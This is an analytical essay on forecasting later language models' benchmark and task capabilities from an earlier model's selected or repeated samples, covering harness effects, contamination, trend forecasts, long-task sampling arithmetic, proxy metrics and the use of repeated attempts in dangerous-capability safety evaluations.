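A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, limits how long it can work and decides whether it may retry. Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness, while the best public system using it scored 62.2%. Anthropic released two versions under that name and reported scores of 33.4% and 49.0% for them, so the versions may explain part of the difference. Still, the 29-point difference is larger than nine of the ten errors in the table.

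The 62.2% score, an eleventh case, came from a heavily engineered system and was only 1.5 points below what Claude 3.7 Sonnet later scored on one attempt. The best such systems often retry and use knowledge of the benchmark, so selection was probably only part of the reason for the high score.

Harnesses also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major harness upgrade in February 2026 that significantly raised scores. Epoch AI then retested the most important models. The set of tasks also changes, as OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 missing tasks as failures would lower its single-attempt score from 63.7% to 62.3% and its selected score from 70.3% to 68.8%.

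Even in the same harness, a model's score depends on how much computation it may use. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats capability as a curve of score against computation, and regards a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models under the same protocol and across the same wide range of computation, because newer models often need larger budgets to reach their higher scores.

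The FrontierMath pairs don't meet this standard. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at a medium level of reasoning, but its successor in the table is GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI (2025) described an earlier Pro model, o3-pro, as a version of o3 designed to think longer. One attempt by GPT-5.4 Pro may therefore use far more computation than one by GPT-5, which could explain some of the gain over the selected score.

Tier 4 scores are harder to compare because the test was revised. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs, and all models together had solved 42%. GPT-5.5 later scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2. GPT-5.4's ten-run score was about 37 points below GPT-5.5's score, but a change in the problems could explain some of that difference, so neither result belongs in the main table.

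### Contamination and the upper limit

A model trained on a test's problems or solutions may score well without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. If this affects only the successor, the earlier model's selected score will look too low as a forecast. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain rate this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had been trained on some of its problems and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

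Tests can also pass faulty programs. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software project maintainers reviewed programs that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. A small check for the opposite error found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for one of 27 issues. If the passing programs of later models have different faults from those of earlier models, equal scores won't mean equal quality.

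FrontierMath has some protection against contamination because Epoch AI withholds part of it from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. OpenAI has access to all the problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these results are no evidence that access to the solutions raised the model's score.

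Tests also become less useful as models approach a perfect score. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived ranking from September, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, and the next two models, from other developers, were within a point of it. A forecast of 98% for a successor to one of these models would be unlikely to miss by more than two points, even if the forecaster knew nothing about the successor.

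Percentage points understate differences between scores near 100%. Comparing the odds of success, p/(1 − p) for a score p written as a fraction, partly corrects for this. GPT-5 Pro's selected score of 17% was 14 points below GPT-5.2 Pro's score, and GPT-5.2 Pro's odds were about twice as high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's selected score of 82% was 15 points below Claude Opus 5's score, and Claude Opus 5's odds were about seven times as high. The two forecasts missed by similar numbers of percentage points, but the second missed by much more when measured in odds.

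Later forecasters will have better records to use. Snorkel AI (2026) runs a harder programming test, Senior SWE-Bench, and reports how often each model solves a task in one trial, in at least one of three, and in all three. Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks with one attempt, 40% more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, which implies about 44% for the older model. Because the three-trial scores are public and use the same harness for every model, a developer can't choose the number of attempts to suit its announcement.

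### Against trend forecasts

A selected score is useful only if it adds information that simpler forecasts lack. The best comparison is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which researchers from the MATS programme and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its selected score in the same month.

The researchers forecast SWE-bench Verified scores in two steps. They first fitted a straight line relating leading models' release dates to their Elo ratings, which come from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these ratings to test scores. In a trial on 38 older models and six other tests, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points for leading models.

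The researchers made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, the effort that goes into prompts, tools and retries to get the best from a model. The low-elicitation forecast used only scores from their own simple harness, which allowed 50 messages and did not use best-of-n sampling. The high-elicitation forecast also used the best public results. The paper's main forecasts for the start of 2026 are 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high, though it also gives 55% and 85% in one place. The researchers warned that the forecasts might be too low because they left out the rapid growth in computation at inference.

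On 5 February 2026 Anthropic reported 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, without parallel sampling.

| Forecast from February 2025 | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, low elicitation | 54% | −27 |
| No improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | −18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selected score | 70.3% | −11 |
| Trend, high elicitation | 87% | +6 |

The high-elicitation trend was about twice as accurate as the selected score and, unlike that score, came with a date. The low-elicitation forecast was the worst of the four, but 81.4% is not quite a fair test of it, because Anthropic's model could reason at length and nobody appears to have tested that model in the researchers' 50-message harness.

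The two kinds of forecast erred in opposite directions because progress on the test slowed for a time. In Keenable's compilation, each new Claude model gained 9 to 16 points at first, but later ones gained 0.5 to 3.7. A trend fitted to the fast period would tend to overshoot. By September 2026 scores had passed 87%, so the high-elicitation forecast was at most about eight months early.

Selection predicted more accurately over a shorter horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's selected score from September 2025 was within a point of Opus 4.6's score four months later. A forecaster relying on the February trend in September would have missed by six points. This is a single case, and the September forecast drew on seven more months of information than the February trend.

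Both methods underestimated the later score on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's trend projection put the score at 70% in the first half of 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI found this plausible, partly because a later model could get most of the way there by reliably solving the 57% of problems already solved at least once (the pooled score). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the revised test. If the two versions of the test are comparable, the projection was 17 percentage points too low and the pooled score was 30 points too low.

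Expert judgment was further off. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then. Most others on the same forecasting panel had expected even lower scores on both tests.

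Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were too low, partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

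Selected scores can correct part of this bias. GPT-5's best-of-32 score, measured two months after Todd's forecast, was already 14 points above the 32% Todd expected more than a year later. A forecaster who knew that score had good reason to reject Todd's figure. But nothing in the same samples indicated that a later model would pass 90% within a year, and even Epoch AI's estimated limit for all the models of October 2025 was only 70%.

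## What later models can do that selection did not show

In principle, GPT-5 could have written every FrontierMath solution that later models found, because a model that samples at random gives almost any text some probability, including a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. Calling a solution "within reach" is therefore informative only if the model would have succeeded within a practical number of samples.

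That number varies enormously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of its Astra model solved or advanced ten open problems with roughly $2,000 worth of tokens, or $200 a problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars when a newer model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. At $200 an attempt, a million dollars buys 5,000 attempts. That many attempts give an even chance of at least one success if the model succeeds once in 7,200 attempts on average, but only a 0.5% chance if it succeeds once in a million.

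### Why long tasks use up the samples

Suppose a task has L steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. The earlier model gets each step right 90% of the time and the later one 99%. The later model completes the task with probability 0.99^L, so the matching n is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − 0.9^L)ⁿ ≥ 0.99^L.

| Steps | Earlier model succeeds | Later model succeeds | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|
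| 10 | 1 time in 2.9 | 90% | 6 |
| 20 | 1 in 8.2 | 82% | 14 |
| 50 | 1 in 194 | 61% | 180 |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | about 17,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 13% | about 200 million |

A forecaster who had worked out n on ten-step tasks would draw six samples from the earlier model. On 100-step tasks, a set of six would include a success only about once in 6,300 tries, so the forecaster would not predict the later model's 37% success rate.

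The result depends heavily on the assumption that every mistake is fatal. If both models notice and fix four fifths of their mistakes, their success rates per step become 98% and 99.8%, and the matching n for 100 steps falls from 17,000 to 12. If only the later model does this, n rises to about 64,000. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that recovery from mistakes was the main thing their agents learned in training, so a forecaster can't assume that the recovery rate stays the same from one model to the next.

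### Choosing at each step

The earlier model needs far fewer samples if someone selects at every step. Suppose it writes two candidates for each step and the selector keeps a right one if there is one. A step then fails only if both candidates are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, the same as the later model's failure rate. A 100-step task takes 200 candidate steps this way, compared with 1.7 million steps in 17,000 whole attempts. Selecting among whole attempts takes so many more because one wrong step ruins an attempt even if the other 99 are right.

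Choosing one of two candidates 100 times has only the same effect as choosing among 17,000 whole attempts, which is 14 bits of selection by the formula log₂ n. The formula gives 100 bits for the 100 choices, but 81% of the time both candidates are right and the choice makes no difference.

It is hard to find a selector that can judge unfinished work. A test suite or an answer key can judge only the result. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. If the selector picks correctly only 90% of the time when only one of the two candidates is right, the success rate per step is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 97.2%, and the model completes 6% of the tasks instead of the 37% it would complete with a perfect selector. Matching that 6% by selecting among whole attempts would still take about 2,300 attempts and a perfect check at the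 end.

If a person selects the outputs, much of the skill may be the person's. nostalgebraist raised this problem about prompts that people tune by hand, where the test measures the person and the machine together. A later model working alone also has to do the person's part.

### How fast tasks are getting longer

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the time that human experts typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the horizon of the best public models at up to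 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task squares the model's chance of success. The next table applies this to tasks that a successor completes half the time.

| Successor's horizon, relative to the earlier model's | Months at that pace | Earlier model succeeds | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|
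| 2 times | 3.6 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 times | 7.2 | 6% | 11 |
| 8 times | 10.8 | 0.4% | 178 |
| 16 times | 14.4 | 0.0015% | about 45,000 |

On this assumption, repeated sampling gives a cheap preview of the next half year and almost no preview of the year after next.

Success rates on real tasks seem to fall less with task length than the simple rule predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Squaring the March agents' 23% gives a prediction of 5% for the longer tasks, well below the estimated 13%. To match the October agents, the March agents would have needed at least three attempts at each shorter task and four at each longer one. These are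 minimums because the calculation assumes that the tasks in each group were equally hard, and they clearly weren't. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Under the constant-mistake rule, four attempts by Opus 4.5 would be enough to match one by Opus 4.6 on a 12-hour task. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the number of attempts needed to match it could be anywhere from two to about 6,500.

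### The noise-removal thesis

In a 2021 post, nostalgebraist argued that most of what was new about large language models was already present in the smallest GPT-2, and that making models bigger mainly removed noise from those abilities, so they showed up more reliably. If so, selection would be an excellent guide to later models.

The argument is that any extra capacity goes first to the kinds of text a model predicts worst, because its loss is highest there. Each ability should therefore appear early, in a poor form, and improve gradually. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters identified every US president as George Washington, and that only models with about three billion had learned the order of presidents. nostalgebraist instead gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The name the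 small models rated most likely was often wrong, but the right one was often in their top ten. nostalgebraist also pointed out that BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper after some training on each task.

The post acknowledged one sudden jump, in GPT-3's arithmetic. A later note added two tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where scores rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters. Jumps like these may weaken the thesis less than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues later found steady improvement on hard tasks once they took enough samples to detect rare successes.

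nostalgebraist's forecast was that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Abstract reasoning would remain a relative weakness, and little would come of it.

The part about reasoning was wrong. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 26, 2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) reports that the proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The model produced the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed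 the next day.

The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space one needs to turn a needle in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025), the mathematician Nets Katz called that a once-in-a-century kind of result. The new proof came 19 months later and covers all dimensions, so it would be hard to call it banal.

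The thesis behind the forecast is harder to judge, because nostalgebraist was writing about pretrained models that got bigger, while the models of 2026 had also been through reinforcement learning and could reason at length. The proof doesn't show what size alone would have achieved. But for GPT-2, the idea that the ability was already there has no practical meaning. Given a two-second horizon and the constant-mistake rule, its chance of completing a 27-hour task is one in a number with more than 14,000 digits. The rule is too pessimistic, but no plausible correction would make it practical to draw enough samples to expect a success. If "noise" includes failures this frequent, the thesis is compatible with any later model.

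### Which gains were rare successes?

Earlier models could have produced some of the mathematical results of 2026, but nobody had asked them to. One of Astra's ten results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been an open question in group theory. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that two models already available to the public, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, later proved it too in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who tried this knew that a proof existed and what the answer was, which must have helped them choose what to ask. Still, a forecaster who had asked Sol the question a few dozen times might have predicted the result.

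Some results probably require a model to make several unusual choices in the same attempt. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no software to search through proof strategies. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, said that to find the disproof a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, move the question into algebraic number theory, and know a specialised part of that field well. If a model did each of these independently in one attempt out of ten, it would do all four in one attempt out of 10,000. A successor that did each of them half the time would do all four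 in one attempt out of 16.

Failures are harder to interpret. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried Astra on other major problems without success, but had not spent much on any of them. In September a newer model solved Navier–Stokes with a far larger budget. Because both the model and the budget had changed, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra would have solved it with 10,000 agents.

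OpenAI does not appear to have published how often earlier models failed to prove the local smoothing conjecture, so it is unclear whether they could have proved it occasionally or not at all. FrontierMath offers better evidence. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, well above the 57% that Epoch AI's 127 pooled runs had reached. If the revised test is comparable with the original, at least 30 of the 87 points came from problems that none of the 127 runs had solved. Most forecasters would not have drawn enough samples to see these problems solved, though earlier models may have been able to solve some of them once in 1,000 attempts.

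Researchers can now properly test whether selection could have revealed later models' abilities. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 major problems in early October 2026. Researchers could give the solved problems to older models whose training ended before the solutions came out, and use a proof checker to select correct answers. If an older model failed a problem 10,000 times, its success rate would very probably be below one in 3,300. The model might still be able to solve the problem, but selection would probably not show this within a practical number of attempts.

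### Changes outside the samples

Sometimes a developer changes something that the older model's samples can't reflect, however many are drawn. New training data is the simplest case. nostalgebraist ran a blogging bot on a series of models, and when the bot moved from a version of GPT-2 to a 2.7-billion-parameter model from another developer, it occasionally began writing in languages other than English. nostalgebraist thought this was just the result of the change in training text.

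New inputs and tools also let later models do things that selection could not show. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Claude could not look at a photograph or search the web in late 2023. Its answers from that time therefore contain no information about how well a later version would read a chart. Increasing a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, also makes new tasks possible. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, so no selection among its answers would have shown whether a successor could connect a remark in the first chapter of a novel with one in the last.

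Changes in training goals are probably the most important source of surprise, because developers make them often and rarely describe them. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance of this happening in 2025 below 20%, though their rules were slightly stricter. OpenAI attributed the result to new general methods of reinforcement learning and a lot of computation at inference. The answers sampled from an earlier model would have come from one that had never been trained to reason for hours. Forecasters face the same kind of problem when a later model learns something about its user that no earlier model had.

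### When the old model's best was better

Forecasts based on selected outputs can also be too high. Suppose an older model's poems average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15, and its successor's average 65 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 100 poems from the older model scores about 88. The successor's typical poem scores about 23 points lower, and even its best of 100 scores only about 78.

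This could plausibly happen because a pretrained model imitates thousands of writers, including some very good ones, and later training to satisfy a grader can leave it with a single competent manner. It is less clear how often this has happened. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's proofs spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its central idea deep in the paper without comment, which Yuen considers typical of proofs by ChatGPT. In *AI #196* (November 2026), thezvi covered an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis but still described AI writing as remarkably bad. Neither compared a new model's typical prose with an older model's best, so this is weak evidence for a decline. An easy test would be to have readers compare the two without knowing which is which.

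A more common problem may be that quality hardly improves in areas where nobody can check the answers automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A good selected output in such an area shows what is possible, but developers have no easy way to train the next model to match it.

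### A signal when every sample fails

If every sample fails, repeated sampling doesn't show how far a model is from success. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid this problem by giving the model an expert-written solution and measuring how well it predicts each token. Patel (2026) explains in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* that a model unable to solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when they appear in context.

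The long-task example shows why this could work. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. But running the model once through a correct solution gives 100 measurements of how well it predicts the next step, enough to estimate the 90% success rate to within a few percentage points.

At each token t, Patel and colleagues compute a measure mₜ, such as the expert token's rank in the model's list of predictions or whether it is among the top five. They also compute a weight wₜ, which might be larger for rare tokens or where the model is uncertain. The score for a solution is the weighted average

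Σ mₜwₜ / Σ wₜ.

Combining ten measures with eight kinds of weight gives 80 scores, all from a single pass without the model generating any text. nostalgebraist's list of presidents was an informal version of the same idea.

The main experiment ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Three stronger models wrote the "expert" solutions. Patel and colleagues fitted a formula that combined the 80 scores on four of the tests, then used it to rank the models on the other two. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a ranking by the best single score and 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. Although the last two tests were not used to fit the formula, 60% of the models were.

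In a second experiment, which is closer to a forecast, Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from the amount of computation. But on five of the ten tests, predictions from loss or computation were more accurate. On one of those five, the new method was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from computation was almost exactly right.

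The method is a weak way to forecast a successor when an average hides a step the model would almost never produce. If a model gives 99% probability to each of 99 steps in a proof and one in a million to the remaining step, the one original idea, its average is still 98%. Its chance of writing that proof unaided is about one in 2.7 million, whereas a model with 98% on every step would succeed 13% of the time. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof may have been a step of this kind. The model is also scored on each step with all the earlier steps correct, so the score doesn't measure whether it could recover from its own mistakes.

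The method also needs an existing solution, so it can't be applied to open problems. For a poem, the closest thing to an expert solution is another poem, and a model could write a better one that has almost no words in common with it. Patel and colleagues haven't tested the method on agents, long documents or open-ended writing, and the forecasts over time come from a single model with seven billion parameters.

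## Using selection as an early warning of dangerous capabilities

Most forecasters want to avoid errors in either direction, but safety evaluators worry mainly about forecasts that are too low. They test whether a model could, for example, help with a serious cyberattack. If the forecast is too low, the developer may not have safeguards ready when a model gains that ability.

Letting a model make many attempts at a task can reveal a dangerous capability before it becomes reliable. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts, a later model, or the same one after more fine-tuning, may succeed every time. Evaluators call the gap between this early warning and reliable success a safety buffer.

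Repeated attempts also show what a persistent user could get from the present model, in which case n should reflect how many attempts a user could make. When forecasting a later model, n has to reflect the expected improvement instead, even if nobody would run the present model that often.

### Counting an expert's help

Some tasks are so hard for a model that it fails every one of hundreds of attempts. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed ways to measure how close a model is to completing such tasks. Google DeepMind (2024) described the paper as exploring mechanisms for a future "early warning system".

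One of these methods, expert best-of-N, uses a human expert as the selector at every step. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

1. The model proposes N possible next actions.
2. The evaluators sort the proposals by the probability the model gave them, with the most probable first.
3. The expert picks the first proposal that seems likely to make progress.
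4. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until it finishes the task or runs out of messages.

If the expert picks the proposal in position i, the evaluators count this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Adding up the bits and converting them to a probability gives

estimated chance of unaided success = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …,

with one factor for each step. If the expert picks the first, third and second proposals in a three-step task, the help comes to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144. Unlike the selection bits log₂ n, this cost depends on the position of the chosen proposal and not on the length of the list.

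Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks made up of puzzles, calculations and short programs. To measure the actual success rate, they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o 100 times on each task without help. In three further runs per task, an expert chose among 16 proposals at each step.

| Task | Actual success rate | Estimate from expert's help | Actual rate divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
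| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% | 240 |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 17 |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 0.2% | 455 |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 0.4% | 198 |
| Writing scripts for a number sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 6 |
| Solving a gift-exchange puzzle | 48% | 1.7% | 28 |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 5.0% | 8 |
| Calculating with Fibonacci numbers | 29% | 1.7% | 17 |
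| Calculating a running time | 25% | below 0.05% | over 500 |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |

Every estimate was too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test to err. The estimates also failed to put the tasks in the right order, with a rank correlation of only about 0.07 with the actual rates. Højmark and colleagues also left failed expert runs out of the averages, which can only have raised the estimates.

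The main fault is that accepting even the first proposal on the list counts as one bit of help, which halves the estimate. For the doubling task, the formula gives the estimate of 0.4% if the expert accepts the first proposal eight times in a row, since (1/2)⁸ = 0.0039. Adding ten trivial steps to a task, such as printing a greeting, would divide the estimate by about 1,000 but hardly change the actual success rate. Højmark and colleagues concluded that no general rule can turn these bits into an accurate probability, because an easy task with many steps can need as many bits as a hard task with few.

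The formula is less biased on hard steps. Suppose a share s of the proposals would make progress and the proposals come in random order. If s is 100%, the formula always gives 50%. If s is 50%, it gives 31% on average, and if s is 10%, it gives 8.3%. A task with one such hard step and nine certain ones has an actual success rate of 10%, but the average estimate is 0.016%. The nine certain steps cause almost all of this underestimate.

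Phuong and colleagues intended the method for tasks that a model fails without help. Højmark and colleagues had to test it on easier tasks, because measuring a very low success rate directly would take too many runs. The method may therefore do better in its intended use than in this test, but a few runs would still give a noisy estimate. On a step where 10% of the proposals are useful, more than half of all runs would give an estimate of 1.8% or less. Counting all the useful proposals among the 16, instead of stopping at the first, would reduce both the noise and the underestimation, but the expert would have more to read.

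### What a record of failures rules out

Phuong and colleagues also used a method that needs less expert time. They divided a task into milestones, started the model from a prepared state at each one, and multiplied the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. Højmark and colleagues found that when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the actual rate fell within the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as it usually would in practice, the actual rate was above the interval for seven tasks, because models also reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out.

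In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what such a record implies about many later attempts. A model with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone would still fail all forty attempts 2.5% of the time. At that rate, it would pass all four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

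How quickly the risk grows with more attempts depends on what a failure costs. If p is the chance of passing each of k milestones and B is the number of attempts, counting every try at a milestone, the chance of completing the task is roughly

- Bpᵏ if each failure sends the model back to the start
- (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the model keeps the milestones it has passed.

Both approximations hold only while success is rare. Using exact calculations, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that, given the record of 40 failures, the chance of completion stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts in the first case but only 10 in the second.

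Both limits assume that the model is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, and evaluators can't check this with the test. The limits also apply only to the model tested. A successor with twice the chance of passing each milestone would be 2⁴ = 16 times as likely to pass all four in a row.

### How many attempts cover the gap between tests

Developers test models at intervals, so a warning has to come early enough to allow for progress before the next test. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defined critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines computation, model size, data and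 better algorithms in one measure, and a sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Google DeepMind planned to choose warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within that distance of a critical level. The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* objected that the testing intervals were an aim, not a commitment. The risk assessment section of Google DeepMind's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the idea of a buffer but gives no numerical interval. The company may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

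The 2024 framework didn't specify how many attempts a model should get. At AlphaCode's rate, a thousandfold increase in sampling is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training, so previewing a sixfold increase in training takes 6³ = 216 samples. At the rate implied by Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, about 13 are enough. Ten attempts would therefore be too few at either rate, and 100 would be enough only at the second. Neither rate comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator would have to measure the rate on similar but harmless tasks.

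These numbers are for previewing what a successor will typically do. Showing that it will rarely succeed takes far more attempts. If the constant-mistake rule for long tasks holds, a successor that can handle tasks twice as long has a success rate on a given task equal to the square root of the present model's. To be 95% confident that the successor's rate will be below r, the evaluator has to see the present model fail

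n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r²)

times without a success. For a successor that can handle tasks four times as long, r⁴ replaces r². The months in the table assume METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Successor's success rate must be below | Failures needed, tasks twice as long (3.6 months) | Failures needed, tasks four times as long (7.2 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 47 |
| 10% | 299 | about 30,000 |
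| 1% | about 30,000 | about 300 million |

A dozen failed attempts are some evidence that the model tested next, three months later, won't complete the task reliably, but almost no evidence that it won't succeed one time in ten. For some capabilities, that success rate would already be dangerous. The rule is probably too pessimistic for real tasks, but even with a much less pessimistic rule, the 1% target would be out of reach for tests that take hours per attempt.

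### How developers use repeated attempts

A common way to judge a new model is to compare it with earlier ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes checking whether a new model scores lower on relevant tests than one its developer has already judged safe enough to release. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cybersecurity than Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

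Such comparisons assess the present model, and repeated trials can too. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a summary of the system card from June 2026, Anthropic averaged Mythos 5's capability scores over five trials. Those trials could also show how many tasks the model completed at least once. That count would be a better guide than the average to its successor's capabilities, and it would require no further runs.

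A developer's policy may also require a model's capabilities to be some distance below a danger level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was more specific, expressing the distance as a sixfold increase in effective compute. A developer that relies on repeated attempts could be similarly specific by publishing n and the improvement it is meant to cover.

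Anthropic has since moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months. AINews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* says that the company had become less certain about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. At the growth rate METR found, the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple in six months, so a buffer set for a three-month interval would be too small for a six-month gap between reports.

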